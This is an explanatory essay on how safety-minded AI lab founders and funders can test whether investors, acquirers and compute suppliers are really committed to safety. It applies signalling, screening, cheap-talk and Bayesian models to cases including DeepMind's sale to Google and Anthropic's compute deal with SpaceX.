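# How safety-minded founders and funders can verify a partner's stated commitments

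## Why a partner's priorities are hard to observe

An AI lab trains advanced AI models. It needs money from investors and computing power, which it gets by buying specialised chips or renting them from a company that owns data centres. Some founders and funders of labs think these models could do great harm and even escape human control. They want partners who would accept delay or expense to prevent that. "Partner" here covers investors, acquirers and compute suppliers, as well as the lab itself when a funder is deciding which lab to back.

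The dependence can be very large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the money raised by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, roughly six times its cash on hand.

A lab looking for that kind of help may have several partners to choose from, and all of them will say they care about safety. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI are labs, Nvidia is the leading seller of AI chips, and Google and Microsoft both invest in labs and rent computers to them. A founder who chose partners by asking who supports safety could not rule out any of the five.

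### What each kind of partner could do later

An investor with votes or a board seat can press for faster releases or help remove a chief executive, and even an investor without votes can decline to join the next funding round. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock-market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Partners can't use those shares to outvote the founders, but they can still withhold whatever else the lab needs from them.

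An acquirer gets much more control. It can cancel projects, reassign staff, and release models that the founders would have held back. Dina (2026) reported a small, ordinary case from September 2026 in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’: Haize Labs sold*. Beacon had bought Haize Labs, a startup that attacks AI systems to find their faults, and would direct its work at Beacon's 45 software companies. Haize's founders may have wanted that, but Beacon now decides whose systems the team tests.

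A compute supplier can influence a lab without owning any of it. It can raise prices, serve other customers first when chips run short, or let a contract lapse, and a lab halfway through training a model has few alternatives at short notice.

When a funder is choosing a lab, it is the lab's priorities that are hidden. Once the money has arrived, the lab can spend it on making models more capable instead of safer, abandon its published commitments, or sell itself to a buyer the funder would never have backed.

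### What "committed" means

Almost anyone can be concerned about safety, so testing for concern is not very useful. A better measure is how much money, time or control a partner would give up for safety without being forced to. A partner is "committed" if it would make the sacrifices the founder expects to ask for, and "uncommitted" otherwise. These labels simplify a scale, and the cut-off depends on the deal. An investor who would tolerate a three-month delay is committed enough for a lab that expects short delays, but not for one that may have to shelve its main product.

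A partner gives something up for safety only when it does more than it would for profit alone, and profit alone justifies some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. All of them care only about profit, yet they spend on safety because accidents cost the firms money and a safer model lets the supplier charge more for access. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may spend too little because it captures only part of the benefit. The analysis covers faults such as toxic output and unqualified legal advice but not catastrophic risks, where the commercial motive may be a good deal weaker. A safety team or safety budget therefore doesn't show whether a partner cares about safety beyond its effect on profit.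 Better evidence is that the partner spends more, waits longer or gives up more control than is profitable.

### Three questions inside one promise

A founder who asks whether they can trust a partner is asking whether the partner is sincere now, whether it will remain sincere, and whether the person making the promise can bind the organisation.

A partner's promise will hold only if it is sincere, the commitment lasts, and the person making it has the authority to bind the company. One of these can easily be true without the others. A sincere executive may retire, or may stay on and face a competitor who has just released a better model. Testing an executive's sincerity now can't detect such drift after the deal. An executive may also be sincere and stay committed but lack the authority to keep the promise. Because all three conditions must be met, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a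 founder is 90% sure that a partner is sincere, 70% sure that a sincere partner will stay so, and 80% sure that the person speaking can bind the company. The chance that the promise holds is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. Being certain of the partner's sincerity would add only about six percentage points.

Documents can answer much of the question of authority, unlike the other two questions. According to Anthropic's filing, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A funder who wants to know whose promise counts at Anthropic would learn more from those clauses than from meeting any one person there.

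### Hidden type and hidden action

A partner's sincerity is harder to observe, because the partner holds the evidence and has a reason to present it favorably. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic analysis of this problem, using the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer can't tell good cars from bad ones, so both kinds sell at the same price. In Akerlof's numerical case, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which makes the average car worth only 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Prices above 2 fail too, because they don't bring any better cars to the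 market.

In economics, a hidden type is a quality that only one side of a deal can see. A partner's type here is its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Akerlof observed that dishonest dealers drive honest ones out of a market, which is a further loss beyond what cheated buyers lose. His reasoning partly applies to investors. A committed investor expects to forgo some profit, so it can't afford to pay as much for the same stake unless it counts safety as part of what it is buying. A founder who can't tell the types apart and takes the best price will therefore tend to choose the uncommitted investor.

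The comparison is weakest where it assumes experience, because the car's owner has driven the car. A company that has never had to choose between a launch and a safety delay may not know which it would choose, in which case even an honest answer about its priorities is a guess.

Hidden action is a different problem that begins after the deal. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave the example of a patient who cannot check whether a physician is working as diligently as possible. The patient sees the result, but luck also affects it, so a bad result does not prove poor care. A lab has the same problem with a supplier that promised to reserve chips for safety research. If the chips don't arrive, the supplier may have broken its promise, or demand may really have jumped. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* adds that the parties cannot usefully write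 a duty into a contract if a court could not verify whether it was performed.

Better selection helps when a founder can't observe a partner's priorities (hidden type). When the founder can't observe what the partner does (hidden action), the remedy is monitoring, or payments that make the promised conduct worthwhile. A founder may need these even with a well-chosen partner.

### Signals, screens and cheap talk

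A founder can learn about a partner's hidden priorities from what the partner chooses to do, how it responds to choices the founder offers, or what it says.

A signal is an action the partner chooses that may reveal its type. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, took education as his main case: an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see a degree, which the applicant decided to get. He kept the word for features that people can alter and called fixed ones, such as age, indices. Signals can mislead precisely because people control them. If a degree were equally cheap for everyone, everyone would get the same amount of education and employers would learn nothing from it. (The exact condition belongs with the view that only costly actions are informative.)

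In screening, the uninformed side moves first by setting a test or offering a choice of terms. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) provides the standard example. An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from accident-prone ones can offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. Careful customers choose partial cover because they seldom expect to claim, while accident-prone customers buy full cover. The insurer can then infer each customer's risk from the policy they choose.

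Rothschild and Stiglitz call an outcome separating when careful and accident-prone customers choose different insurance contracts, and pooling when they choose the same one. The terms also apply to other actions. In their model, separation hurts only the careful customers, who would have full cover if there were no accident-prone customers. The accident-prone are no better off as a result. Committed partners could be in the same position, giving something up to prove a commitment they already hold.

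Cheap talk requires no sacrifice and binds no one, but it can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagined a firm, Rayco, deciding whether to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If an able Sally would be bored by the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays enough more that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and Rayco will learn nothing from her claim. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. If the speaker always wants the same response, talk is not informative in any equilibrium.

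A would-be partner who wants the deal whatever their priorities is in Sally's second situation, though few real partners fit it completely. An investor who would be stuck for years with a lab that keeps postponing its products has some reason to admit to impatience beforehand, and Farrell and Rabin show that partly shared interests can support vague but truthful talk. They also remark that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. Working out how much a founder can learn by talking therefore takes measurement as well as theory.

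Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied signalling theory to AI developers and argued that public statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent by themselves. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct, but a developer can issue a statement without changing much of what it does. Rosenstock also warned that if a signal demands too much of a company, no company may be able to send it and stay competitive.

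The White House accord of September 2026 is a current example of pooling. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories to the same four-point plan, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. All six may be sincere, but a founder cannot rank them by a plan they all signed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The audits could be more informative, because companies can differ in whom they hire, what they let the auditors see and what they do about the findings.

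### How much a test should change a founder's mind

Spence described hiring as a process of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The rule for doing this is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that a partner is committed, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a committed partner passes the test as an uncommitted one does.

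Suppose that 30% of would-be partners are committed, an invented figure used as the running example from here on. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If a test, such as signing a set of principles, is one that both committed and uncommitted partners pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds. Out of 100 partners, 27 of the 30 committed ones and 63 of the 70 uncommitted ones pass. Committed partners are therefore 27 of the 90 who pass, which is still 30%, so the founder learns nothing from the result.

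If 30% of partners are committed, a partner who passes a test has a 50% chance of being committed when the test's likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3. Raising that chance to 90% requires a ratio of 21, meaning that committed partners are 21 times as likely to pass as uncommitted ones. If only 10% of partners were committed, a partner who passed the same test would have a 70% chance of being committed.

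Failing a test has a different likelihood ratio from passing it. Suppose 99% of committed partners and 90% of uncommitted ones would agree to put a safety promise in writing. Agreement has a ratio of 1.1, which raises the probability that a partner is committed from 30% to 32%. Refusal has a ratio of 0.1 (1% divided by 10%), which lowers it from 30% to about 4%. Easy tests like this are worth running because the few partners who fail are probably uncommitted.

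Several tests together can give stronger evidence than one, because their likelihood ratios multiply, but only if each test adds new information. A second or third dinner with the same well-prepared executive adds little.

### Four views on how to tell

One view is that founders should talk to the people in charge and judge them, partly by testing them informally, as DeepMind's founders did when choosing between Google and Facebook. This approach depends on how accurately anyone can judge sincerity from conversation, particularly when the other person wants the deal and is practiced at persuading.

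A second approach is for founders to disregard what a partner says and look at what it spends money on. This is reliable only if costly actions are easier for committed partners than for uncommitted ones, and a rich uncommitted partner may be able to buy the same reputation.

On the third view, founders should offer terms that only a committed partner would accept, especially those about control rights (the legal power to decide whatever the contract leaves open). This works if uncommitted partners reject such terms, and if the terms remain in force once the partner has more power than the founders.

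The fourth approach is to extend trust in stages and check the partner's conduct at each one. It is the only one of the four designed to account for changes in the partner's priorities over time. It relies on good behaviour at low stakes predicting good behaviour at high stakes, and on the founder still being able to leave once the stakes are high.

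## The view that founders should judge people through conversation

No contract can list every decision that advanced AI might force on a lab's owner, investor or supplier. When the contract doesn't cover a decision, the result depends on how the people in charge think. Supporters of this view conclude that founders should spend time with those people to learn how they think. A young lab may have little other evidence, because a buyer that has never owned an AI lab has no record of keeping or breaking promises to one.

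Conversation also takes only an evening or a week, requires no prior commitment from either side, and lets the founder follow up on vague answers. An executive may have memorised a statement about safety, but the founder can ask which past launch they would have delayed, for how long, and who would have made the decision. Someone who has thought seriously about giving up revenue for safety will probably have an answer ready, while an uncommitted executive has had less reason to think about it and would have to improvise. If Farrell and Rabin are right that people lie less than theory predicts, even blunt questions may work better than a cynic would expect.

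### How much a direct question can reveal

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much an answer can convey when the speaker has something to gain from it. In their model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then acts on it. The message affects them only through that action. Both want the action to depend on the fact, but the sender wants it shifted in one direction by a fixed amount, the bias *b*.

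Suppose the longest delay an investor would tolerate is between zero and ten months, with every value equally likely. The founder wants to estimate this limit accurately. The investor wants the estimate to be one month too high, because seeming patient helps it win the deal. It doesn't want a much larger error, because it would then be stuck with a lab whose delays it can't tolerate.

The founder can't rely on an exact figure. If the founder believed the figures investors gave, an investor with four months of patience would claim five. If the founder learned to subtract a month, the investor would claim six. But a vague answer can still be truthful. In the most informative equilibrium, investors with less than three months of patience say they have little and the rest say they have plenty. The founder then estimates 1.5 months for the first group and 6.5 for the second, the midpoints of the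 two ranges. An investor with exactly three months would like the founder to estimate four. Both estimates are 2.5 months away from that, so this investor has no preference. Less patient investors prefer the low estimate and more patient ones prefer the high estimate, so nobody gains by lying.

The number of different answers that can be truthful depends on the bias. In Crawford and Sobel's worked example, the truth is spread evenly over a range of length 1 and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. An equilibrium with *N* distinct messages then exists only if

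2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

A bias of one month in ten (*b* = 0.1) allows two messages, and a bias of about three days (*b* = 0.01) allows seven. At two and a half months or more (*b* ≥ 0.25), only one message is possible, so the founder learns nothing. Talk is therefore informative only as far as the two sides' interests overlap. Even then it can fail, because the founder ignoring whatever the investor says is always an equilibrium too.

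A founder can use this when choosing whom to ask and when. An investor with several other labs to back has less reason to exaggerate than one whose fund depends on this deal, and both may be more candid before negotiations start. But the model assumes that the partner knows how the founder will use each answer, and a founder can try to prevent this by disguising the question.

### Hassabis's dinner with Zuckerberg

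By 2013 DeepMind, a London AI lab founded three years earlier, was short of money, and Google and Facebook were interested in buying it. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, had dinner that year with Mark Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his history of DeepMind.

Hassabis brought up AI, and Zuckerberg was enthusiastic. Hassabis then raised virtual reality, augmented reality and 3-D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see how much more AI would matter than the rest. According to *Book review*, an essay about Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis rejected him for this reason, even though Facebook had offered more money than Google. DeepMind sold itself to Google in early 2014.

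If Hassabis had asked directly whether AI was the most important technology of the age, Zuckerberg would have known what to say, as would anyone trying to buy an AI lab. But he had no reason to hide his enthusiasm for virtual reality. He may even have expected it to please Hassabis, who used to design video games.

The political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, from *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), helps explain why this can work. Signals are statements or actions whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, so a liar can send them as easily as an honest person. Indices are statements or actions that observers believe are tied to what someone intends or can do, which makes them harder to fake. An ambassador's assurance of peace is a signal, while a private message home, if someone intercepts it, is an index. Jervis's indices can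 include behaviour, unlike Spence's.

Zuckerberg's reaction was an index because he didn't know what Hassabis was looking for. A hidden question also means the founder doesn't have to spot a lie, which people do poorly in experiments. However, Jervis warned that people can manipulate an index once they learn that others rely on it. Any company hoping to buy a lab can now read about the dinner in Mallaby's book and coach its chief executive not to seem too enthusiastic about 3-D printing. A founder who wants to repeat the test needs a new question, and should probably write down beforehand which reactions would count as failing, because otherwise it's easy to excuse a bad answer from someone likeable.

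### What the dinner measured

Hassabis tested whether Zuckerberg thought AI mattered most. An owner who sees AI as one promising technology among several may underfund the lab and is unlikely to worry much about what its models could do. But someone can think AI matters most and still want to build it as fast as possible.

Google's co-founder Larry Page shows that a person can hold one of the two beliefs without the other. *Book review* credits Google's founders with a better grasp of AI's future than the company's later chief executive had, and mentions Page's position that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Page would presumably have passed the test at dinner even though he didn't share the fear that humans might lose control.

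To estimate how much the dinner could have told Hassabis about commitment to safety, suppose that 80% of committed acquirers and 50% of uncommitted ones would pass by ranking AI above the other technologies. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 (80% divided by 50%), which raises the running example's 30% chance of commitment to about 41%. Failing has a ratio of 0.4 (20% divided by 50%) and lowers the chance to about 15%. With these invented figures, the dinner gave Hassabis a fair reason to be wary of Facebook, but a pass from Google would have been weak evidence that Google was committed to safety.

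Hassabis seems to have read Zuckerberg's enthusiasm correctly. In March 2014 Facebook agreed to buy Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, for about $2 billion, and in 2021 it renamed itself Meta after the virtual world it hoped to build. But Facebook had also hired the prominent researcher Yann LeCun in December 2013 to set up an AI lab, so Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for other technologies did not mean he neglected AI.

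The founders' other evidence about Facebook had more to do with safety. When they raised governance, meaning who would control the technology and how, Facebook's negotiator brushed the subject aside. The negotiator knew what DeepMind wanted and could easily have humoured the founders, as most uncommitted buyers would have done. The dismissal is informative for the same reason as a refusal to put a safety promise in writing, because both fail an easy test. The main reason to doubt this evidence is that a negotiator whose job is to settle the price may not speak for the chief executive on anything else.

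The dinner may have mattered less to the outcome than the story suggests. In discussing why DeepMind also turned down an offer from Elon Musk, *Book review* argues that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. If so, he might have chosen Google no matter what Zuckerberg said. We also can't check Hassabis's judgment of Zuckerberg against later events, because Facebook never owned DeepMind.

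### Hassabis's argument for "real trust"

After the sale, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating legal structures that would limit Google's control of their most advanced work. Hassabis drew a lesson from this that supports judging people. He argues in Mallaby's book that trying to negotiate a "trustless" structure, one that would hold even if the two sides distrusted each other, damages the real trust that works in practice.

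To design such a structure, each side has to describe how the other might betray it. A founder who asks for the power to block a launch is telling the owner that they expect recklessness. The owner may then wonder whether the founder would use that power to bargain for other things, and both may become more careful about what they share. Yet many decisions that affect safety are made without a lawyer. A manager decides which team gets the spare chips, or a researcher decides whether to mention a worrying result before it is certain. People make those decisions better when they trust each other.

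Falk and Kosfeld's experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) gives the argument some support. One player could set a minimum for how much a second player had to do for them, or leave the choice free. Most of the second players did less when the first player set a minimum. The experiment shows that control can provoke resentment, but the players were strangers in a laboratory playing for small sums, so it is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be between two companies with billions of dollars at stake.

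The bigger difficulty is that trust between two people doesn't automatically pass to their successors. According to *Book review*, Mallaby documents considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who by then ran Google, and Google's founders were no longer active enough to offset Pichai's focus on the nearer term. A legal right would have survived this change in leadership, but however well Hassabis had judged Page in 2013, he was now dealing with someone else.

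Hassabis also has a motive to believe that informal trust is better, because he stayed at Google without the independence that DeepMind had sought. Even if he is right about the damage, it doesn't follow that founders should do without legal protection. Hard bargaining probably causes less offence before a sale, when both sides expect it, than between colleagues several years later. A founder who accepts his argument could settle control rights before signing and then avoid reopening them.

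### Musk's week with Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, publicly vouched for the AI lab Anthropic after meeting its staff. SpaceX had recently absorbed Musk's own AI lab, xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with Anthropic. In February Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" and had written that it hated Western civilisation (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

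Musk explained his change of mind in posts that Willison (2026) quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. He had spent a lot of time the previous week with senior members of Anthropic's team to understand what they did to ensure that Claude was good for humanity, and "was impressed". He added that nobody he met had set off his "evil detector". He said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps, but reserved the right to take it back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He was also willing to lease Colossus 1, he said, because SpaceX had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2.

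The terms came out over the following months, as both companies prepared to go public. SpaceX's first public filing, dated 20 May, gave the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, but SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, added that neither could give notice during the first three months. It also showed that the deal had grown to about 325,000 chips and now included part of Colossus 2.

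Anthropic's own filing of 26 October described a much larger arrangement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the two companies' accounts side by side:

| | SpaceX's amended filing | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | during 2029 |
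| Neither side can give notice until | three months in | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Cape Fear Advisors also quoted Musk as writing on 28 May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had requested the short term. A few days later, SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator that the company did not substantially depend on the deal. They wrote that if the deal ended, SpaceX could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

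The right to reclaim compute may not be legally binding, although it sounds like a safety measure. Roytburg pointed out that the press release did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The right would matter most before early 2027, while neither side can give notice. After that, SpaceX can leave for any reason with 90 days' notice, so the right would only let it act sooner. Musk's wish to have the right is weak evidence of his motives, because a supplier worried about dangerous AI would want a way to cut off a reckless lab, and so would a competitor looking for leverage.

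### A verdict that suits the judge

SpaceX had strong business reasons to approve of Anthropic. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* described Colossus 1 as having capacity that Grok's users had never filled. Renting it out would bring in revenue and avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down shortly before SpaceX's public share sale, expected in June. The deal would also help OpenAI's main competitor while Musk was suing OpenAI's leaders. An analyst told Roytburg that Colossus 1 alone could bring SpaceX more than $2.5 billion a year in cash profit, since SpaceX had already paid for the building and the chips.

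Colossus 1 may also have suited SpaceX's own models poorly. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had delays passing data between Colossus 1 and two other sites more than ten miles away. Old network equipment and a mix of chip generations made the problem worse. Constantin took this to mean that SpaceX didn't really have surplus capacity, whereas Axios emphasised weak demand for Grok. Under either explanation, SpaceX benefited from renting out the site.

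Musk's approval can't show that meeting people is a good way to judge them, because he had reason to approve whether or not his "evil detector" worked. He may still have been sincerely impressed, and Anthropic may have deserved his approval.

A hypothetical example shows how much a stake in the deal can weaken a test. Suppose a judge with nothing to gain passes 80% of committed partners and 20% of uncommitted ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a pass raises the chance of commitment from 30% to 63%. A second judge is equally perceptive but needs the deal, and so finds a reason to pass half of the people they would otherwise fail. This judge passes 90% of committed partners and 60% of uncommitted ones. The ratio falls to 1.5, and a pass raises the chance of commitment from 30% to only 39%.

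A rejection from the judge who needs the deal is as informative as one from the judge with nothing to gain. The first rejects 10% of committed partners and 40% of uncommitted ones, and the second rejects 20% and 80%, so the ratio is 0.25 for both. Founders should therefore take their own doubts about an attractive partner more seriously than their approval. Hassabis's rejection of Facebook is partly this kind of evidence, because he gave up money by turning it down, although he may have gained computing power.

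Musk's earlier judgments also tended to match his interests. According to *Book review*, he recognised Hassabis's ability early but turned against him in 2014, after DeepMind chose Google's offer over his own. He later called Hassabis an evil genius, citing as evidence Hassabis's past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

Anthropic could also easily have prepared for the meetings, since Musk wanted to know how it made Claude good for humanity, and any lab's leaders can rehearse an answer to that. Anthropic badly needed the chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in early 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, Anthropic's bias was large, because it wanted Musk's approval whatever the truth was. A week of meetings gives more chances than a dinner to catch an evasive answer,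 but the people answering knew what impression they needed to make.

To show that Musk's method works, we would need cases where he turned down a profitable customer that later behaved badly, or where the customers he approved later behaved better than those he refused. Willison noted in June that SpaceX has since sold computing capacity to Google as well, although Musk had been criticising Google's AI lab for years. If SpaceX will rent chips to any lab that can pay, its approval doesn't show which labs are committed.

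### What Anthropic could know about its supplier

Anthropic's leaders could judge Musk during the same week. They would have met someone who had called their company evil three months earlier and now wanted its business. The change was welcome, but it was also evidence that his opinion could quickly change back. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Musk had once been among the loudest in warning that AI threatened human existence and now spoke of a world of abundance. Gene Munster, an investor, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and described the other 20% as a bet on Musk himself.

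Musk's authority to bind SpaceX was easier to check. SpaceX stated in its amended filing that he would be able to elect a majority of the board and control the outcome of shareholder votes. He can therefore commit the company as few executives can, but that power leaves nobody inside it well placed to hold him to a promise. SpaceX also told investors that it could take capacity back for its own projects if it needed to.

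Anthropic could also look at how SpaceX's AI business had treated other people. The night before the announcement, xAI gave developers two weeks' notice that it was retiring several Grok models, and Willison quoted one customer who had just spent time and money moving to one of those models. He also noted that the gas turbines powering Colossus 1 had at first run without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls. These facts don't show how SpaceX would treat a customer paying billions of dollars, but SpaceX's managers had not arranged them to impress Anthropic, so they are closer to what Jervis calls indices.

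SpaceX's need for revenue is probably a better guide to its behaviour than Musk's opinion of Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government. SpaceX would therefore lose a great deal by cutting Anthropic off. It would have less to lose if another customer were willing to pay as much for the chips, or if Grok became popular enough to need them.

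The short notice period would help Anthropic if it ever chose to slow down. At full capacity it owes about $3.1 billion a month, and bills of that size put a lab under pressure to keep selling. From early 2027, it could give notice and stop paying 90 days later, without having to persuade Musk that the slowdown was justified. SpaceX could leave just as quickly, and Anthropic would then have about three months to replace several hundred thousand chips.

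## The view that only costly actions are informative

Musk's praise for Anthropic cost SpaceX nothing, and the accompanying deal brought in billions of dollars. Some people would say a founder can learn nothing about SpaceX's priorities from either. They would look instead for something SpaceX did that would have been too expensive for a company indifferent to safety. Their reasoning comes from Spence's model of hiring, which also shows when an expensive action is uninformative.

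### How education separates workers in Spence's model

In Spence's hiring example, a Group I worker produces 1 for an employer and a Group II worker produces 2, but the employer sees only their education, which adds nothing to output. A unit of education costs a Group I worker 1 and a Group II worker 0.5, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units of education belongs to Group II, and pays those workers 2 and everyone else 1. Only reaching *y*\* raises the wage, so each worker gets either no education or exactly *y*\*. Reaching it adds 1 to the wage and costs a Group I worker *y*\* and a Group II worker *y*\*/2. It is therefore not worthwhile for Group I if *y*\* is above 1, and is worthwhile for Group II if *y*\* is below 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only Group II gets the education, and the employer's belief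 turns out to be right.

An education threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs Group II almost twice as much. Even Group II workers can end up worse off when education separates the groups. If half of all workers are in each group and nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.5. With separation, a Group II worker earns 2 but has less than 1.5 left after paying for education.

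Spence also found outcomes in which everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose the employer treats workers whose education falls below some low threshold as Group I and everyone else as average. If the groups are equal in size and the threshold is under 0.5, all workers get the education, because they would lose more in wages without it than it costs them. This can last indefinitely. Published safety policies may work the same way if a lab gains no credit for having one but would look reckless without it.

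A signal can separate more productive workers from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive workers less. Spence pointed out that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. If workers could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit wouldn't deter the less productive workers, and three would cost the more productive workers more than they would gain from the higher wage.

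### The same condition for a partner

For a partner, the prize is whatever it gains from the founder choosing it. The net cost of an action is what the partner gives up, minus anything it values about the action for its own sake. An action separates the two types when

net cost to a committed partner < prize < net cost to an uncommitted partner

Suppose the prize is worth $100 million. To win it, an investor could pay an independent group to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and hold back the products of its other companies until the tests are finished. The fees and lost sales would total $140 million for either a committed or an uncommitted investor. A committed investor values the added safety at $80 million, so it would come out $40 million ahead. An uncommitted investor places no value on the added safety and would end up $40 million behind, so only the committed investor would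 act.

The action separates the two types because its cost differs between them, not because the cost is large. If the net cost were $90 million for everyone, both types would take the action, and at $110 million neither would. An action that cost a committed investor nothing and an uncommitted one $140 million would separate them just as well as the original, and would save the committed investor $60 million. A founder who hears that a partner has spent a large sum on safety should therefore ask how much greater the net cost would have been for a partner who didn't care.

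Real partners miscalculate, or have reasons the founder doesn't know about. Suppose 80% of committed partners and 10% of uncommitted ones act, a likelihood ratio of 8. Of 100 partners in the running example, 24 of the 30 committed ones and 7 of the 70 uncommitted ones act. A partner who acts then has a 77% chance of being committed (24 out of 31), up from 30%. For a partner who doesn't act, the chance falls to about 9%.

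### When the prize grows

If the prize rises to $300 million and the costs stay the same, the committed investor gains $240 million by acting and the uncommitted one gains $160 million, so both act. The founder sees the same generous behaviour as before, but it no longer helps distinguish committed investors from uncommitted ones, and the chance that an investor who acts is committed falls back to 30%.

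Stakes in leading labs have become far more valuable. In 2013, an action costing $140 million would have been a serious sacrifice for almost anyone hoping to buy into DeepMind. That is about 0.1% of the $120.5 billion that Anthropic may pay SpaceX for computing power. Revenue isn't profit, but a supplier hoping for a contract of that size could fund a lot of safety research just as a sales expense.

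*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar difficulty between countries. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If such AI produced enormous economic growth, sums that look large today might soon look trivial. An aggressive government could pay them, wait until it was in a stronger position, and then break its word. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

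One response is to ask for a larger action. With a prize of $300 million, an action between about 2.1 and 5 times as large as the original would again separate committed investors from uncommitted ones. The smallest action that deters uncommitted investors would cost a committed investor about $129 million, or 43% of the prize. That is the same share as when the prize was $100 million and the smallest such action would have cost about $43 million.

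That constant share is a simple case of a general result. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, studied senders whose types vary continuously. They measured waste as the share of a sender's gain from being recognised that it spends on proving itself. Let the benefit of being seen as type *θ* be proportional to *θ*^*β*, and let the cost of any given action be proportional to *θ*^(−*σ*). The share wasted is then

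*β* / (*β* + *σ*)

Here *β* is how steeply the rewards rise for better types, and *σ* is how quickly their cost advantage grows. In the textbook case, both equal 1 and half of the gain is wasted. The formula doesn't include the size of the rewards or the difficulty of the action, so if a founder makes the action harder, partners do less of it but spend just as much. The founder can reduce the waste by choosing an action for which committed partners have a bigger cost advantage.

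The waste grows with the number of competitors. In one version of Frankel and Kartik's model, *N* contenders compete for a single prize and waste a share (*N* − 1)/*N* of their expected gain, or half with two contenders and 90% with ten. A founder with ten interested investors might do better to narrow the list to two or three by easier means before asking for anything demanding. Otherwise a committed investor may reasonably decide to back a different lab.

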